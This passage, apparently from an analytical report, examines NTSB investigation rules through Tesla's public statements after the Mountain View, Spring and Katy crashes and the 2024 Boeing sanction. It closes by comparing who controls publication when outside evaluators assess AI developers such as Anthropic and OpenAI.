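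That result removes the basis for saying that NHTSA had shown a 40 percent benefit. It does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars it was based on were a small and possibly unusual part of the fleet. NHTSA had said in May 2018 that its investigation did not assess how effective the technology was, and after the critique appeared, the agency said only that it was reviewing the critique. Tesla therefore had no sound basis for using the figure to argue that criticism of Autopilot would lead to deaths.

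### What removal changed in practice

The NTSB risked losing access to crash data when it removed Tesla. Fortune's *A Feature of Tesla Cars Makes Crashes Especially Hard to Solve* (2018), published nine days before the removal letter, explains that the car stored its data in a proprietary format that only Tesla could read. Investigators also needed Tesla's cooperation to obtain the data that its cars regularly send to the company. By contrast, the NTSB can read the data from an aircraft's flight recorder on its own.

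The NTSB still got the data it needed. When it announced the removal, it said it still expected Tesla, as the car's manufacturer, to cooperate with data requests, and Tesla had promised continued technical help. The NTSB's later findings came largely from a file called "Carlog", stored on a memory card in the car's media control unit. ABC7 News described the findings released in February 2020 as based on "data from Tesla". The NTSB did not say in its announcements who decoded the file after April 2018. Tesla very probably did at least part of the work, since only manufacturers could read this kind of data as late as January 2020. The NTSB also did not mention a subpoena in its announcements, although it could have issued one.

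NTSB spokesman O'Neil told Claims Journal in February 2020 that Tesla had been in regular contact with investigators and had given them information about its systems. He was describing Tesla's dealings with the agency in general, so the remark is only indirect evidence about the Mountain View logs. Still, the remark makes it unlikely that Tesla stopped cooperating after its removal.

Tesla lost a party's early access to evidence that others had gathered, such as the phone records and the history of the attenuator, and its say in the factual reports. These losses mattered because Tesla disagreed with the agency about its product, but they may not have affected the outcome much. Tesla remained a party to the investigation of the Culver City fire-truck crash, and in autumn 2019 the NTSB still concluded, as it did for Mountain View, that Autopilot's design had allowed the driver to stop paying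 attention.

Relations between the two leaders did suffer. At a November 2019 hearing on a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, Sumwalt praised Uber's openness and said its chief executive "did not hang up on me" when they spoke.

### Recommendations without an answer

By 2020 the NTSB's main complaint about Tesla concerned safety recommendations the agency had made before Huang's crash. In September 2017, after the Williston investigation, it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions they were not designed for. It also asked for a better way to check that drivers were paying attention. The NTSB asks companies to reply within 90 days, but the law does not require them to.

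Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW replied to the board's recommendations. At the February 2020 meeting, Sumwalt complained that Tesla had not answered in 881 days, according to Engadget's *NTSB chair eviscerates Tesla for inaction over Autopilot concerns* (2020). The board changed the status of both recommendations from awaiting a response to "Unacceptable Response".

Tesla said it had updated Autopilot to warn inattentive drivers more often, and in December 2019 it sent Senator Edward Markey a letter defending the system with its own crash data. O'Neil replied that informal contact could not replace a formal response, which the NTSB uses to track progress and decide whether to recommend anything more. The dispute over Huang's crash cannot explain why Tesla initially failed to respond formally, because the 90-day deadline had passed about three months before he died. Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer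 Homendy, was still asking Tesla for a response in October 2021, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*.

The NTSB also criticised the regulator. *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB* (Beene and Levin, 2020) reported that the Department of Transportation had not responded to the earlier recommendations either, although the law required it to. This seems to be wrong, because NHTSA (2018) had answered for both itself and the department in a letter dated 7 February, some weeks late. The NTSB rated the government's response unacceptable on three recommendations, all about crash data.

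In 2020 the NTSB issued nine new recommendations, none addressed to Tesla. It asked NHTSA, which unlike the NTSB can order a recall, to determine whether Autopilot's limits and its foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk to safety, and to use its enforcement powers if they did. Tesla had not acted on these concerns itself. The NTSB also called for driver monitoring standards and asked phone makers to lock distracting functions while a vehicle is moving.

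### Crash data that investigators can read

The recommendations on data addressed the weakness the dispute had exposed. Most cars carry an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as braking and airbag deployment, and investigators can download these with widely available tools. According to Claims Journal (January 2020), a 2006 federal rule required 15 kinds of data. The NTSB had found them "inadequate" even to establish whether the driver or the automation was in control. Tesla's cars have had such recorders since at least 2018, and the company offers the public tools to read them, but the recorders do not give investigators the detailed record of what Autopilot was doing.

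In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand a crash involving automation, and asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record the data and make them readily available in a standard format. NHTSA replied in February 2018 that it was working with industry groups on a standard and would rely on voluntary guidance in the meantime. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, told Claims Journal that manufacturers have "an inherent conflict of interest" when they translate the data, because they may be liable for defects.

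A common standard would have let other people check Tesla's account sooner, though Tesla could still have published it. It would also have made the NTSB less dependent on a company it might have to discipline. Jim Hall, the former NTSB chairman, went further, suggesting that vehicle data get legal protection like that of aircraft recorders. Years later, the government had not adopted the NTSB's proposal. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists the lack of federal recording requirements among the problems the agency examined after a fatal crash involving Ford's driver-assistance system in Philadelphia in March 2024.

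### The family's lawsuit

Huang's family sued Tesla for wrongful death in Santa Clara County Superior Court. They argued that Tesla's advertising had led him to reasonably believe that the car was safer than one driven by a human. They also said a vehicle should not "leave a marked travel lane and accelerate" without the driver's input and cause harm. The preliminary report had described such a movement. The NTSB's findings also supported Tesla's defence that Huang was inattentive.

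Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, shortly before the trial was due to begin. No jury decided whether Autopilot was defective, how much Huang was to blame, or whether Tesla was right when it claimed in April 2018 that it bore no legal liability.

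## Later disputes over early statements, 2021 to 2026

### Musk and the crash in Spring, Texas

Three years after its removal, Tesla had a better case for commenting early on a crash. On 17 April 2021, a 2019 Model S hit a tree in the Houston suburb of Spring and caught fire, killing the two men inside. Neither man was behind the wheel when rescuers reached the car. Local police said they believed the driver's seat had been empty when the car crashed, and their statement led to wide press coverage and questions about Autopilot. Within days, Musk wrote on Twitter that the car's logs showed Autopilot had not been enabled.

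It is unclear whether Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation of this crash. If it was, his post again raised the unsettled question of whether a carmaker may publish its own logs; otherwise, the party rules did not apply to him. The NTSB does not appear to have sanctioned Tesla over the post.

In its preliminary report of 10 May, the NTSB (2021) said that Autopilot needs both Autosteer and Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed. Investigators took a similar car to the site and found that the cruise control would switch on there but Autosteer would not. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that the owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into the driver's seat and the other man getting in beside him. In October, after examining the damaged steering wheel and the event data recorder,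 the NTSB reported that both front seats had been occupied at impact and that the car had reached 67 mph.

The NTSB's final report followed in February 2023. The agency found "no use of the Autopilot system at any time" while this owner had the car, as Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters, and said the probable cause was the driver's speeding, alcohol impairment and failure to control the car. The driver had apparently moved to the back seat after hitting the airbag, according to Fortune (2023).

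Musk was therefore right about Autopilot, and the police were wrong about the driver's seat. CleanTechnica's *Houston Area Tesla Crash* (2021) treated Tesla's statements as confirmed in May 2021, which was a little early, because the preliminary report left open whether the cruise control had been on. The NTSB's final findings agreed with Tesla, but they were not fully independent, because the agency's account of the last seconds relied on information from Tesla, as Engadget noted. The test with a similar car is better evidence on Autopilot because it did not depend on the crashed car's logs.

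The Spring crash is good evidence for Tesla's argument that silence lets false beliefs spread. The police, who had no product to defend, made the error, and the NTSB took 23 days to publish evidence against it. Musk's claim about the logs was also much narrower than Tesla's statement of April 2018, since it concerned whether a system had been on and did not blame the dead driver.

### Boeing's partial penalty

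On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board survived, as AP's *NTSB meets on door plug investigation of terrifying Alaska Airlines flight* (2025) recounts. Boeing signed the party agreement two days after the accident. On 13 March the NTSB reminded the company in writing that it had to protect investigative information.

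On 25 June, Elizabeth Lund, the senior vice president for quality at Boeing's airliner division, spoke to reporters at a briefing on quality improvements. The NTSB, which had not known about the briefing, asked Boeing what had happened and received a transcript. Two days later the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, that Lund had released non-public information and speculated about possible causes. It said some of the information was "either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB". If any of it was unknown to the NTSB, Boeing had told reporters before investigators, although a party must report what it learns to the investigators at once.

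In the same letter, the NTSB complained about Boeing's chief engineer, Howard McKenzie. On 18 June he had said that design and manufacturing had nothing to do with a recent "Dutch roll", a combined rolling and swaying motion, on a Southwest Airlines 737 MAX 8. The NTSB was also investigating that event and had not ruled out either cause.

Boeing apologised on the day the NTSB announced the sanctions. According to Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024), the company said its comments were "intended to make clear our responsibility in the accident". The NTSB objected to Boeing's statements even though the company said it was accepting responsibility, which Tesla had denied in 2018 when the NTSB objected to its statements. In particular, the NTSB objected to Boeing's portrayal of the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for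 the work on the door plug. The NTSB called this false because it does not seek to blame individuals.

The NTSB considered removing Boeing but instead kept it as a party and ended its access to the information the agency produced as it built the factual record. The NTSB also said it would subpoena company witnesses for an August hearing, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question anyone. It planned to interview Lund, and it notified the Justice Department, which was investigating whether Boeing had breached a 2021 settlement over two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

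The NTSB did not explain in the letter why it stopped short of removing Boeing, but the terms suggest some reasons. The investigation concerned work in Boeing's factory, so the agency still needed the company's engineers. The Chronicle's *NTSB rebukes Boeing after top exec discloses detail on Alaska Airlines blowout* reported that Boeing would keep providing technical expertise where needed. The NTSB also cannot fine a company (Newsday, 2024), so cutting off Boeing's access to information gave it a step between a warning and expulsion.

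A partial penalty also keeps the company bound by its agreement. The NTSB told Boeing that it still had to obey the rules on public statements and could yet lose its party status. Tesla faced no such threat in the Mountain View investigation once it was no longer a party. The NTSB may prefer a party that can see little but must keep quiet to a former party that can say anything. However, the agency loses the corrections that the company's engineers could make if they saw the developing record.

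The NTSB's more lenient treatment of Boeing than of Tesla is harder to explain. Both companies had received a warning. Tesla's defiance was more direct, because it made its statement four days after Musk's first call with Sumwalt, while Boeing held its briefing more than three months after the March letter. But the NTSB described the June letter as Boeing's second warning that year for a "flagrant violation" of its rules. The airline, the pilots' union and the cargo carrier that the NTSB expelled before 2018 might reasonably have asked for the same leniency.

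### Tesla speaks first in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 2025 Model 3 went straight where the road turned right at the end of a residential street in Katy, west of Houston, and crashed into a house. Marta Avila, 76, who was inside, died. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving assistance system had been engaged. The system was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which helps with steering, acceleration and braking but leaves the driver fully responsible for the car.

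Tesla gave its version three days later, when Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's self-driving work, released data from the crash on X. He wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car reached 73 mph, and that the driver kept the pedal pressed even after the crash. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the post. It also quotes Musk, who wrote that a Business Insider report on the investigation "makes no sense" and made the general claim that FSD "drives slowly through neighbourhood streets".

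Tesla was probably free to say all this, because it could hardly have breached an agreement for an investigation that did not yet exist. NHTSA announced an investigation on 22 June, the day of Elluswamy's post, but the NTSB did not announce one until 24 June, in a post that Transport Topics (2026) reprints. Until then, Tesla could not have been sure that the NTSB would investigate. Tesla and the sheriff's office were parties to the investigation by 15 July, but the exact date on which Tesla joined is not public.

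The NTSB evidently did not hold the early post against Tesla, because it still admitted the company as a party. The party system's rules bind a company only once it has joined, so a manufacturer that can retrieve its data by mobile network may finish its public defence before investigators ask it to sign anything. After the NTSB's announcement, Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The party agreement would require that silence, but Tesla may have had other reasons for it.

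The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supported the main part of Tesla's account. According to the report, data from the car showed that the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, compared these findings with Elluswamy's post and found that they matched. However, the NTSB did not give the exact figure of 73 mph or mention the pedal after the crash.

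Butler and Tesla had each described part of what happened. The NTSB wrote that Butler had engaged FSD and then overridden it. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) draws the natural inference in its title, but the NTSB had not reached that conclusion and said that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. Investigators had yet to explain why Butler pressed the accelerator, for instance whether he mistook it for the brake, or to say whether a driver-assistance system should let a car accelerate to that speed toward the end of a residential street.

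ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reported that police arrested Butler for manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the preliminary report. Avila's family sued both Butler and Tesla, according to ABC13's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). Tesla was therefore publishing evidence against a man who would soon face a criminal charge and become its co-defendant in a civil case. Nothing suggests that Elluswamy's post led to the arrest, and the sheriff's office said separately that it had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction.

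Tesla also had a commercial reason to answer quickly. Musk was preparing to turn hundreds of thousands of cars already on the road into fully automatic vehicles, and NHTSA was examining how FSD performed in poor visibility in 3.2 million Teslas. These commercial interests give Tesla a reason to publish quickly when the logs favour it and to say less when they do not, as it did about Autopilot's steering in Mountain View, but they do not make the data wrong.

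### How long a party must wait for the facts

Tesla had complained in 2018 that the party agreement would keep it from releasing information for more than a year. The NTSB published its preliminary report 76 days after the Mountain View crash, 23 days after the Spring crash and 26 days after the Katy crash. If Tesla had been a party from the first day in Katy, it would have had to wait less than four weeks to repeat publicly that the driver had overridden FSD.

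The objection is therefore weak for basic facts, and Mountain View now looks like the slowest of the three cases. The comparison is limited, though, because the Katy report is only a few paragraphs long and its central fact, the position of a pedal, is simpler than the sequence of steering, following and acceleration that investigators had to describe in Mountain View. A party is also limited to the facts the agency chooses to release, so after 15 July Tesla could have repeated "greater than 70 mph" but not its own figure of 73 mph.

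Three or four weeks can still be too long to wait when a false story is spreading, as one was after the crash in Spring, Texas. The NTSB could reduce the harm from this delay without giving up control over what is released, since it may release a verified fact before its preliminary report. A party to the investigation can ask it to do so, but the NTSB might not agree to a company's request.

Tesla's complaint still applies in full to analysis, which must wait for the final report. That report took almost 22 months for the Spring crash and 23 for Mountain View. Faster preliminary reports do not shorten this wait, so a preliminary report within 26 days would not have made Tesla's statement of 10 April 2018 permissible.

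### Who controls publication at AI developers

In a crash investigation, the NTSB controls what the company may release and can subpoena evidence that the company refuses to hand over. Outsiders who examine AI developers work under nearly the opposite arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto these reports but can require some redactions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic's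 competitor OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI decides what Transluce may see, receives the report before publication, can request redactions, and bars published results on models that it uses only internally. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation.
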